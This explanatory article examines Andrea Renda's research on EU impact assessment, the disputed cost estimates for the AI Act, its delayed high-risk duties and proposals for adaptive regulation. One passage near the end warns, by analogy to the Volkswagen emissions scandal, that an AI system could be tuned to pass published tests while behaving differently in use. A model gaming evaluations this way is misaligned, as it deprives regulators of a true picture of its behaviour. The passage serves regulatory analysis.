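# Andrea Renda on better regulation, agile governance and regulatory sandboxes for AI

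## How does impact assessment work, and how did Renda apply it to AI?

Andrea Renda is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and teaches digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence. He has spent much of his career studying how governments decide whether to write a rule, estimate what it will cost and find out afterwards whether it worked. His staff biography, CEPS Academy's *Andrea Renda*, also lists him as a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI and of the OECD's network of AI experts, where he co-chaired the working group on risk. In 2021 he led the study that estimated the cost of the AI Act, the EU regulation, adopted in 2024, that sets duties for AI according to risk. The European Commission paid for that study and several of his others.

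### From problem to proposal

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws, which the European Parliament and the national governments then amend and adopt. "Better regulation" is the Commission's name for its system of drafting and reviewing laws, which consists of written guidelines, public consultations, an impact assessment before an important proposal and an evaluation after the law has been in force for some time. An impact assessment defines a problem, compares ways of dealing with it and estimates what each would cost and achieve. It covers the Commission's proposal, so later amendments can make its estimates outdated.

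An impact assessment starts by identifying the problem. Pelkmans and Renda (2014), in *Does EU regulation hinder or stimulate innovation?*, list the usual kinds. A market may fail, for instance because one firm's pollution costs other people money or because buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Existing rules may work badly, an outcome may be unfair, or the EU may have a long-term goal, such as completing its single market. For AI, the problem was the risks to safety and fundamental rights. The summary of the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with the question of what the problem is and why it needs an EU response.

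Officials then describe the baseline, which is what would happen without a new law. The baseline strongly affects the cost estimate because analysts subtract "business as usual" spending, meaning what firms would spend anyway. For example, a firm that already tests its products for accuracy spends nothing extra when a law requires such tests.

Assessors compare the policy options with the baseline. These options range from publishing information, through voluntary codes and co-regulation (where the law sets the goals and industry standards supply the detail), to binding rules that prescribe a technology or a result. For AI, Renda's team was to estimate the costs of three options: no law, duties for high-risk systems only, and duties for every AI system.

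To compare options, analysts estimate the effects of each one, in money where possible. Renda and several colleagues mapped these effects in 2013, and the Commission included the map in its Better Regulation Toolbox. The map separates the cost of meeting a duty, such as buying better data, from the cost of the paperwork that proves compliance. It also sets aside "hassle", which few analysts manage to express in money.

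A draft assessment next goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that reviews the draft's quality. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) on planned liability rules for AI was "positive with reservations"; the Board had also criticised the assessment of the AI Act. An evaluation follows some years after a measure is adopted. Renda and Simonelli (2019), in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*, set out its five criteria: whether the reason for the measure still holds, whether it reaches its aims, whether it does so at the least possible cost, whether it fits with other EU policy, and whether the EU was the right level for it.

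### Two arguments about innovation

The innovation principle is the Commission's commitment to consider effects on innovation whenever it prepares or applies legislation. Tool #22, a chapter of the Toolbox, puts it into practice. According to the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, officials should ask about innovation in public consultations and watch for bias in the replies, since young companies seldom answer. They should also consider flexible designs, such as rules that expire on a set date.

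The idea of an innovation principle came from industry. Renda and Simonelli recount that 12 chief executives of multinational companies wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions in October 2013, and 22 signed a second letter after a new Commission took office in late 2014. They complained that the EU was relying too heavily on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a suspected hazard before the science is settled. Civil society groups saw the idea as a plan for deregulation. After looking at American practice, CEPS researchers warned that rules negotiated with industry can favour established firms at the expense of newcomers, and that the EU should bear this in mind when applying the innovation principle.

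Jacques Pelkmans, an economist at CEPS, and Renda had meanwhile worked from a different premise, that regulation can cause innovation as well as block it. They argued that the result depends on how strict the rule is, how much time it allows, how much freedom firms have in complying, and how certain its content is. Their best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90% within four to five years. The carmakers missed the deadline, but the pressure led to the catalytic converter in 1975 and a better version in 1981. Total emissions of the main pollutants fell between 1975 and 1985, even though Americans drove 34% further.

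A lax rule can do less to encourage innovation. In 1972, the US workplace safety agency set its asbestos limit at 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, although instruments could detect 0.1. Factories met the limit with filters already on the market, so nobody had much reason to develop a substitute for asbestos. A rule that is too strict can fail too, because firms that cannot comply may close. Pelkmans and Renda therefore favour demanding but achievable targets that let firms choose how to meet them.

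This argument is very different from the executives' letters, but it does not defend all EU law. The two authors blame EU chemicals rules for holding back innovation and sharply criticise the rules on genetically modified crops, under which the chemicals company BASF waited more than 13 years before giving up on a new potato in Europe. They concede that no formula exists and that each case needs its own evidence. This is also the argument's weakness, because a drafter learns what to look at but not how strict is too strict. They recommended testing for effects on innovation in every impact assessment. The economics has held up reasonably well. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from another Brussels think tank, likewise concludes that regulation can help innovation, above all where it corrects a failure that markets cannot fix efficiently themselves.

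### Pricing the AI Act

Renda applied impact assessment to the AI Act while the technology was still changing. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) was a joint project of CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. The team surveyed the evidence on AI's harms, compared policies in other countries, analysed 408 position papers from a public consultation and estimated compliance costs. They put money values on the costs but not the benefits, so the study isn't a full cost-benefit analysis.

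Renda and his colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements from a 2020 Commission policy paper, since the legal text did not yet exist. They split each requirement into tasks, took the minutes per task from the German government's standard tables, and multiplied by a wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Then they added the cost of outside purchases and fractions of a staff post.

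| Requirement | Hours of work | Cost of that work | Extra staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none counted | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none counted | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
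| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total comes to 17% of €170,000, which the team took as the development cost of one average AI system, or "AI unit". A system that cost €340,000 counts as two units. To estimate the number of units in the whole economy, they assumed that developers break even, so that customers' spending on AI equals the cost of building it, and divided forecast spending by €170,000. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, rightly singled out this assumption when it reworked the figures for small firms. Treating compliance costs as proportional to spending understates them for a small developer, who needs about as long as a large one to read the law.

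The team then deducted the costs that companies would incur anyway under business as usual. It assumed these would be at most half the total, with data-heavy industries such as IT at that limit and other sectors starting much lower and catching up over time. On average, this reduced the estimated cost for 2025 by 36%. The team also assumed that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. On that basis, the five requirements would cost the EU economy between €347 million and €726 million in 2025. Certification by outside bodies would roughly double the upper figure, to about €1.5 billion.

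Several of these choices lower the estimate. Experts at the team's workshops called €32 an hour too low for AI staff, and staff time makes up about four fifths of the €29,277. The team left out legal advice, for which it found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of delay while a firm waits for its certificate. It also calculated the totals as if an outside body examines each product individually, but its interviewees said that such bodies hardly ever do this for software, because nobody can test software exhaustively. Firms usually create a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, checking and correcting products, and have outsiders audit it, which costs far more at the start.

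### One small firm, one product

To estimate costs for a company with 50 employees that wants to sell one high-risk system, Renda and colleagues used interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. They treated about half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and scaled the other half to the number of staff.

If the company has no quality management system, it pays €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That covers building this system and another for information security, having both audited, training staff, documenting the product and employing one person to keep everything up to date. Running costs in later years are about €71,400 a year. A company that already has a quality management system pays €159,000 to €202,000 in the first year.

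The second range is probably too high because it still includes €62,400 for the full-time overseer, although the team wrote that a company with an existing system would be paying for this work anyway. Without that item, the range falls to roughly €97,000 to €140,000. In both cases, the five requirements cost up to an additional €29,277 a year.

### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20%. His figures came largely from the study by Renda's team. CEPS responded in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*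 (2021), which called Mueller's estimates "grossly exaggerated".

The gap is easy to reconstruct from the study's yearly EU figures, using its higher forecast of AI spending and excluding certification.

| Share of AI spending covered | Business as usual deducted | Cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | €31.3 billion |
| 35% | no | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | yes | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | yes | €2.4 billion |

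Mueller's total matches the top row, which applies the duties to every AI system in Europe. The proposal did not apply them that widely, and CEPS was plainly right on this point. When Tech Monitor challenged him, Mueller replied that sectors making up 35% of the economy fell under the high-risk label and that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. But even 35% gives only about a third of his total. The 35% is also too broad a measure, because the proposal listed particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it listed software that grades students or decides on admission, but not software that sets the timetable.

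He had a better case against the 10% share. Renda's team had written that the share was unknown and would depend on the final definition, and the Commission expected it to be between 5% and 15%. Changing only the share within that range puts the figure in the bottom row anywhere from €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion.

The two sides also disagreed about business as usual, meaning what companies would do without the law. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies must make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller asked why, in that case, a law was needed. The official replied that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on the goodwill of companies. Deducting the cost of existing practice from the cost of a law is standard and correct, but the benefits of precautions that firms were already taking must then be deducted too.

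CEPS's response was weaker on small firms. Mueller had written that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that its numbers were "actually different" and guessed that he had added €330,000 for set-up to €71,400 for upkeep. But the study adds the same costs and gives the total, €401,450, as the upper limit for a company with 100 employees. A sound objection is that this company is too large, since Tech Monitor took Mueller's small business to be one with up to 50 employees, for which the study's ceiling is €319,000. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, extended the claim further, to a typical firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, although only providers needed a quality management system.

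In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving the cost of a quality management system out of the official impact assessment because, they said, most providers already had one. Mueller said he had counted this cost. His €400,000 figure includes it, but his €31 billion figure can be reproduced without it. The study only partly supports the Commission, since Renda's team thought small firms were less likely to have such a system and warned that the initial outlay could keep newcomers out of the market. In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission had dropped some of the study's cost categories. They urged readers to treat the two documents as separate sources, but much of the public argument conflated them.

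### After 2021

The highest estimates were the most widely repeated. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would cut profits by 40% at an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%. That implies a cost of €400,000, the highest estimate for a firm of 100 people starting from nothing. Upkeep of €71,400 a year after that would take about 7% of profits.

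After the AI Act was adopted, the Irish Department of Enterprise used the 2021 impact assessment as the starting point for *AI Act*, its test of the law's effects on small firms. In March 2026, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reported an estimate by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. This is more than twice what Renda's team projected for the EU in 2025, including certification. It also equals their upper estimate of worldwide compliance costs in 2025, so it may come from the 2021 study and should not count as independent confirmation unless company accounts support it.

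## Was the AI Act designed to keep up with the technology?

The AI Act was only partly designed to keep up with the technology, according to a 2026 report on the innovation principle that Renda wrote with co-authors at CEPS. In their case study of the Act, they describe the overall impression as "mixed". They like several features of its design and note how much guidance and consultation came with it. They think these partly make up for poor foresight and too few provisions that would let the rules adapt.

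Renda is not a neutral judge here. The case study describes the cost study behind the Commission's impact assessment as long and detailed, and a footnote discloses that he led the cost study. He also sat on the High-Level Expert Group, whose work the case study describes, but the footnote does not mention this. Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief* introduced him as having advised EU policymakers during the negotiations.

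### Changing the rules without a new law

Amending an EU law normally requires the same legislative process as passing one, and the AI Act took more than three years to pass, from April 2021 to mid-2024. Drafters who expect a technology to change can put the parts most likely to become outdated in an annex, a list at the end of the law, and authorise the Commission to update it. The update takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object.

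The CEPS report praises the 2021 proposal for using an annex in its definition of AI. The definition was broad and largely technology-neutral, meaning it did not depend on one method such as machine learning, and the annex gave the specifics. Negotiators later dropped the annex, and the final definition is in Article 3, which only a new law can change, so the praise fits the proposal better than the Act. Losing the annex may matter little, because the final definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

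The list of high-risk uses did stay in an annex. If schools began using AI in a new and risky way, the Commission could add that use to the list, since education is one of the areas the annex names. It could not add a use in an area missing from the annex, such as companionship. The bans are in Article 5, in the body of the law, not in an annex as the report says. Legislators therefore had to amend the law to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026.

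The Act also ties duties to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk ones and requires little of the rest. This helps the law last, because the duties depend on how AI is used. A company that sorts job applications with a new kind of AI has the same duties as one that uses an old kind.

The Act leaves much of the detail to standards and codes. It requires a high-risk system to be accurate, but leaves it to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to decide how to measure accuracy. They can revise a standard as measurement improves, without a change to the law. A company that follows the official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Most providers check their own systems, except in products that EU safety law already covers. Makers of lower-risk AI can sign voluntary codes of conduct, which the Commission preferred to a quality label because a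 label might have been too complex and costly for small firms.

None of this helps unless someone notices that a rule has stopped working. The indicators in the Commission's impact assessment track compliance, risk and the working of the market, but not innovation, as the authors point out. Regulators would learn whether companies obey the Act, but not whether it had led them to abandon a useful product. The report compares five later consultations that the Commission held on carrying out the Act, and the Commission did not explicitly ask about effects on innovation in any of them.

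### Models without a fixed purpose

Tying duties to uses worked badly for general-purpose AI models. The same model can grade an exam, write a poem and draft computer code, so its developer cannot say in advance which level of risk applies. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations, which were still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act places duties on the models' developers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. A new AI Office inside the Commission is responsible for enforcing them.

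The CEPS authors welcome the addition of the AI Office as a source of central support and guidance. But they observe that the added rules for general-purpose models depart from the Commission's original intention to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

They also criticise the Commission for preparing the Act without a foresight exercise, a structured study of several possible futures. The 2021 cost study used forecasts of AI spending, but these cannot show whether the legal categories will still make sense. In a foresight exercise, the Commission could have considered what would happen to those categories if one model could serve almost any use. This was already plausible, because in mid-2020, nearly a year before the proposal, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write articles from a short written prompt.

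### One duty, two machines

The report's most serious criticism is that the Act's text is too prescriptive to be flexible, yet too general for a company to know what to do. A law can state broad principles and let people work out how to apply them, or it can give precise instructions for each case. The authors think the Act falls between the two. They give human oversight as an example of a duty that would need interpretation in each setting, comparing autonomous vehicles with a hospital triage system.

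Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, spot faults, overrule it and stop it. If an emergency department uses software to rank patients by urgency, the overseer might be a nurse who can look at a patient and change the order. The hospital still has to decide whether the nurse must check every ranking or only the doubtful ones, and what to do if a busy nurse accepts nearly all the rankings without checking.

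The passenger in an autonomous vehicle may be asleep, and a collision may be less than a second away, so nobody can overrule each decision in time. Oversight would have to take another form, such as a remote operator, limits on the roads and weather in which the car may drive, or an automatic safe stop. The Act leaves cars to EU vehicle-approval law and requires legislators to take the Act's duties into account when they write AI rules under that law.

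A bare principle, such as keeping the system under effective human control, would let both the hospital and the carmaker find their own methods. With a detailed rule, the hospital would at least know what to do. Article 14 prescribes abilities that suit the nurse much better than the passenger, and it still doesn't answer the hospital's practical questions. The authors think the Commission could have planned from the start for an AI agency to gradually publish guidance on such questions.

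Companies therefore depended heavily on the standards, which came late. The CEPS report calls the standardisation process "too clumsy". In February 2026, six months before the main high-risk duties were due to apply, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) warned that the standards would not be ready. It added that official guidance was still pending and that several countries were still setting up their enforcement authorities. DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that wanted a delay, but its account of the standards agrees with the CEPS report.

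The standards, which were supposed to be the easiest part of the system to update, thus delayed the rest. The delay shows the danger of fixing a start date in law when committees outside the legislators' control have to supply the necessary detail. It does not refute the case for co-regulation, since revising a standard should be quicker than writing the first one.

### The Scrutiny Board's objections

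The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found other gaps before the Commission published its proposal. In its impact assessment, the Commission argued that a single set of EU rules would make European companies more competitive by increasing trust in AI and sparing them differing national laws. It admitted that compliance costs could delay high-risk products or drive them abroad. According to the CEPS report, the Board objected that the Commission had not convincingly shown that these costs would not disadvantage European innovators and newcomers.

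The Board made a similar criticism about small firms. The assessment said they would get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, lower certification fees, free advice, and standards that would save them design work. It did not estimate how many firms would use this help, how much they would save, or whether the savings would cover their fixed costs. The Board repeatedly called this omission a major shortcoming.

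The Commission already had an estimate from Renda's team of what compliance would cost a small firm, but no estimate of how far the promised help would reduce that cost. A later review therefore has no benchmark for judging whether the help worked, which makes the Act harder to adapt.

### The Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, was the Act's first major revision. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the full duties for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs or assessing loan applications, would move from August 2026 to December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys, is August 2028.

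The EU amended the AI Act quickly. Negotiators reached a political agreement in early May 2026, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. CERRE's *The Digital Omnibus* called the Commission's willingness to revise such recent laws encouraging, and that praise is fair with regard to speed.

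The Omnibus does worse on other standards that Renda uses. Adaptive regulation sets its review points and triggers in advance. The Act had no trigger that could move its start date, so legislators had to pass an emergency amendment. The Commission's proposal included such a trigger, under which the high-risk duties would start a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will need another amendment.

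The Commission also proposed the Omnibus without a full impact assessment, publishing a shorter staff document instead. Another case study in the CEPS report, on auctions for renewable energy, suggests how Renda and his co-authors might judge this. They accept that the Commission could skip the assessment there because an earlier law had already settled the main choices, but they regret that nobody compared the effects on innovation in a structured way. The argument for an assessment was stronger for the Omnibus, because the Commission could have proposed a shorter delay, a delay for small firms only, or lighter duties on the original date.

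The case study does not apply this argument to the Omnibus. It lists the Omnibus beside the AI Office and its advice service as a later improvement, and attributes the delay to slow standards. This is lenient, because a delay also has drawbacks. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that the postponement could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules. A proper impact assessment would have had to estimate how many systems would escape the rules this way.

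People who find the Act too demanding were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

Renda does not appear to have published an opinion on the Omnibus under his name alone. He and J. Scott Marcus, a colleague at CEPS, chaired a task force on EU digital law, which planned to discuss the Omnibus at its April 2026 workshop. But the task force's report, which CEPS scheduled for launch that September, was meant to reflect discussions among companies, academics and campaign groups, so it can't be taken as his personal view.

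### Can any AI law be future-proof?

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks the aim itself is mistaken. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), he argued that neither pausing the Act nor pressing ahead would make it future-proof. He wrote that what matters is whether a law provides for monitoring its effects and changing in response.

In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel contrasts future-proofing a law with waterproofing a material. Engineers can make a material waterproof because water always obeys the same physical laws. AI systems, he argues, develop abilities that nobody can deduce from earlier versions, so a rule that fits today's systems may not fit the next ones. His main example is the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act.

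Schrepel also checked eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria for adaptiveness. About three quarters require someone to collect data on the law's effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. He rates the AI Act above most of the others for learning from experience, because it has an AI Board that can propose amendments and it requires a yearly review of the high-risk and banned uses. Yet the Commission can decide that no change is necessary. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission remove a high-risk use that no longer poses a significant risk, if the overall level of protection does not fall, contrary to Schrepel's claim that it can only add such uses.

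Renda would start by keeping basic principles and rights in the law itself and moving technical limits into rules that officials can change quickly. AI developers would send regulators a continuous stream of machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could start a review once the evidence crossed an agreed threshold, and regulators for data protection, competition and product safety would share what they learn with each other.

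Renda and his co-authors agree with the first step, which is why they praise the annexes. They mostly blame preparation and drafting for what went wrong, saying that the Commission skipped foresight, planned too little guidance and relied on a slow standards process. But Schrepel thinks better preparation would still have failed, because nobody can list the surprises in advance.

The example of general-purpose models supports Renda more than Schrepel, because GPT-3 was already public when the Commission wrote its proposal. But lawmakers will not foresee every development, and Schrepel is right that a law needs a way to respond to the ones they miss. He too would keep rights and liability rules stable, so he accepts that part of an AI law can last. For example, a rule against discrimination in exam grading still applies when a new model comes out. His argument is strongest against fixed technical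 rules.

Schrepel's proposals would do less to reduce the uncertainty that the CEPS report criticises. If many more bodies could start a review, companies would have to track many more possible rule changes, and small firms have the fewest staff to do it.

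## What would Renda change in how the EU makes rules for fast-moving technology?

Renda wants the Commission to compare its options under several possible futures, write rules that change on terms set in advance, and study the combined effect of all the laws that apply to a sector. These proposals come mainly from two reviews of the innovation principle, which he wrote with colleagues in 2019 and 2026. Neither review is fully independent, because the Commission's research department, which sponsors the principle, paid for both. That department is also supposed to help other departments apply the principle, and the second review suggests giving it, or the Commission's in-house research centre, a larger role.

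### Two reviews of the innovation principle

Renda and Simonelli examined how the Commission had applied the principle in 2017 and 2018, including through Tool #22 (then Tool #21) and "innovation deals". In an innovation deal, companies and public authorities that thought an EU rule was blocking a new product could ask the Commission to clarify the rule. One deal, signed in April 2017, concerned a way of treating waste water for reuse. Officials could use any flexibility already in the law but could not suspend it.

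The principle had had little effect on EU law by 2019. It had no clear legal basis or agreed definition, few officials knew about it, and those who had to apply it often lacked the skills. The authors still saw promise in it and urged the Commission to state officially that the principle did not mean deregulation and was compatible with the precautionary principle.

Seven years later, *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) found most of the same problems. The Commission had published no guidance on balancing innovation against precaution and had gradually abandoned innovation deals.

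The new study covers the 219 impact assessments that the Commission published between 2020 and 2025. The researchers drew up questions from Tool #22, such as whether foresight had shaped the baseline, and had versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude score each document. The scores were 1 for clear evidence, 0.5 for partial or ambiguous evidence, and 0 for none. CEPS researchers supervised the models and checked the results.

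| What the study looked for | Documents | Share of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions foresight, scenarios or long-term trends | 66 | 30% |
| Uses foresight to shape the baseline or the options | about 33–44 | 15–20% |
| Explicitly assesses effects on research and innovation | 40 | 18% |
| Considers sandboxes, pilots or experimentation clauses | about 22–33 | 10–15% |
| Includes innovation indicators in its competitiveness analysis | 13 | 5.9% |
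| Links its test for small firms to their capacity to innovate | 5 | 2.3% |
| Names Tool #22 | 1 | 0.5% |

The study gives the shares for 13 and 5 documents as 6.2% and 2.4%. These fit a total of 209 rather than 219, as does its figure of 33.5% for documents with a small-firm test. The authors may therefore have calculated all three before adding the last ten documents, though the differences are too small to matter. Only the impact assessment of the AI Act names Tool #22.

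A bigger problem is that the results depend on how strictly one counts. The share of assessments that assess effects on innovation is 18%, compared with up to about 35% in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's figures for the years before 2020. But the study also cites the European Parliament research service's count of 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 24 assessed effects on economic innovation and another 33 did so partly, so the share is 17% or 40%, depending on whether the partial ones count. Some of the apparent fall could come from stricter scoring.

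The scores also do not show what happened to an idea. A sandbox counts once an assessment considers it, even if the Commission later drops it, as it did with the sandbox considered for the European Media Freedom Act after the Board asked for a better analysis of the effects. The authors do not report how often the models agreed with one another or with a human reader, and they warn against treating the results as fully accurate.

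The counts also don't show that Tool #22 caused anything. Co-regulation was already common in EU law before the tool existed. The sample leaves out laws that the Commission proposed without an impact assessment, such as the Digital Omnibus, and officials probably analysed innovation least for these laws.

### Several futures instead of one

Most of the documents that mention foresight use it only for background. One, on investment products, cites the Commission's yearly foresight report for a figure on green investment. The Commission tried to use foresight more seriously for a law on plants made with new genetic techniques, when its foresight centre held a workshop on long-term trends in February 2022. But the study found that officials generally do not describe several futures and test each option in all of them.

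Renda and colleagues recommend that officials use a method called backcasting where the future is uncertain. Officials would describe futures that are probable, plausible or merely possible, choose the one they prefer, and work backwards to the policies that would lead there.

A single baseline can mislead. Suppose officials in 2021 compare detailed duties for each listed use of AI with lighter duties that they will review after two years, and estimate the net benefit of each option in millions of euros.

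| Option | AI stays specialised | One model serves many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed duties | 100 | −60 |
| Lighter duties with a review | 70 | 50 |

If the baseline assumes that AI stays specialised, the detailed duties have the higher benefit, at 100 against 70. Once officials also consider the second future, the detailed duties have the higher expected benefit only if that future's probability is below about 21%.

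The study also mentions maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this case, that option is the lighter duties. Maximin is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but one far-fetched disaster can determine the result, so a lot depends on who chooses which futures to consider. Choosing the preferred future is also a political decision, yet the study proposes that Commission departments work it out together.

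### Tools for each stage

The study reproduces a simplified version of a map that Renda drew in 2025, but its reference list omits the original. The map arranges newer regulatory methods by the stage at which officials could use them. The table shows some of these methods, with illustrative examples in the last column.

| Stage | Tools | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Horizon scanning, stress tests, suggestions from the public | Look regularly for new abilities that existing rules do not cover |
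| Designing a rule | Outcome-based rules, co-regulation, access to data interfaces or AI systems | Limit a grading system's error rate instead of prescribing how to train it |
| Experimenting | Sandboxes, pilots | Try a new safety test with a few companies |
| Drafting | AI-assisted drafting and analysis of consultation replies | Check a draft for conflicts with existing law |
| Enforcing | Automated supervision, predictive analytics | Flag a sudden rise in reported errors |
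| Reviewing old rules | Software that analyses legal texts | Find two laws that demand the same document |

A data interface, or API, lets one computer system request data from another. If a law makes a company open one to regulators or outside researchers, they no longer have to rely on the company's own reports.

The map lists options to try, and the EU has already had discouraging results with this kind of access. A 2015 law required banks to open customers' accounts to other payment companies, but it did little to bring newcomers into the market. The Digital Services Act gave approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, but this has not yet led to enough scrutiny of how the platforms moderate content. Renda and colleagues blame weak implementation and the fact that companies know far more about their systems than regulators do.

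The authors illustrate the gap in knowledge with the Volkswagen scandal. The carmaker installed software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. The authors warn of a much more dramatic version under laws such as the AI Act, where most companies check their own systems. A developer could tune a system to pass a published test, and a regulator who saw only the results would not know how it behaved in use.

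Renda and colleagues recommend more detailed guidance and training, and they hope the Commission can draw on its Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. But they write that few people in the Commission, if any, have the necessary skills. Guidance won't make up for that; regulators need enough specialists to test systems in real use, with cases the developers have not seen.

### Rules that change on set terms

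Planned adaptive regulation is a way of making rules when nobody can predict how a technology will develop. The rule sets out when officials will review it, what evidence would lead them to change it and what the change could be. The 2026 study traces the approach to the United States and points to examples at the European Medicines Agency and in the Netherlands. It recommends teaching Commission staff how to build such decision points into a rule and when to prefer a small or reversible step to an option that works only if the forecast comes true. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* supports a similar "adapt-and-learn" approach.

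For example, a rule might let schools use AI software to grade exams if teachers re-mark a random fifth of the papers and report how often they change the grade. The rule would also set a review after two years, when the education authority must publish the results and decide whether to keep, tighten or relax these requirements.

If teachers change more than 5% of one product's grades in a term, schools must re-mark every paper that product grades until its maker has fixed the fault. If the share of grades changed stays below 1% for the whole two years, schools may cut re-marking to one paper in ten, but after a year the requirement returns to one in five unless the authority renews the relaxation.

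Even a rule this simple should require a minimum sample before it is triggered. If teachers normally change 3% of grades and re-mark only 100 of a product's papers in a term, the rate will exceed 5% by chance about one time in twelve. With 1,000 papers, this would almost never happen. Reversibility also costs money, because schools can return to marking by hand only if they keep enough teachers to do it.

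Critics of adaptive rules object that companies cannot plan if the law keeps changing. Schrepel (2026) favours such rules but takes the objection seriously in *Adaptive Regulation*, warning that a law officials can alter at will may lead to arbitrary enforcement. To prevent this, he wants a clear structure for observing a law's effects, triggering a change, carrying it out and learning from it. In the exam example, a software company does not know which duty will apply in three years, but it knows most of the possibilities and what would lead to each.

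A fixed rule offers more certainty in principle, but not always in practice, as the late postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties showed. Uncertainty is a stronger objection to rules that leave their content to later standards or guidance. According to Renda and colleagues, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board has warned that relying too much on these can create legal uncertainty and so harm innovation. Adaptive rules are therefore better suited to setting thresholds, test methods and reporting duties than to deciding whether a product is legal.

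Schrepel disagrees with people who think broad wording makes these mechanisms unnecessary because courts and regulators can apply a general principle to new cases. He argues that no interpretation could have fitted general-purpose models into the AI Act's original design. This is a good answer, but planned triggers can also fail when technology changes in ways the drafters did not expect. The exam rule can adjust how many papers teachers re-mark, but it would not help if teachers stopped using exam software and pasted essays into a general chatbot, because nobody would report those grades. Planned adaptation works for changes that the drafters can roughly foresee, but someone needs the power to reopen the whole rule when other changes occur.

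### Whole sectors and skipped assessments

A company that sells AI to hospitals may have to follow the AI Act, medical device law, data protection law and cybersecurity rules. An impact assessment of one law can easily miss their combined cost. Renda and colleagues suggest replacing the innovation analysis in each assessment with a yearly report on research and innovation in each sector. Alternatively, they suggest reviving two kinds of study that the Commission has largely given up. Cumulative cost assessments add up what different laws cost one industry, as CEPS did for steel, aluminium, glass and ceramics. Fitness checks examine all the EU laws in one policy area, and the Commission has started one for digital law to follow up the Omnibus.

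These are among the study's most useful ideas for AI, because so many laws overlap. But a sector report should be used alongside the analysis of single laws. It might show that hospital suppliers spend too much on documents, but not which duty to cut or what protection patients would lose.

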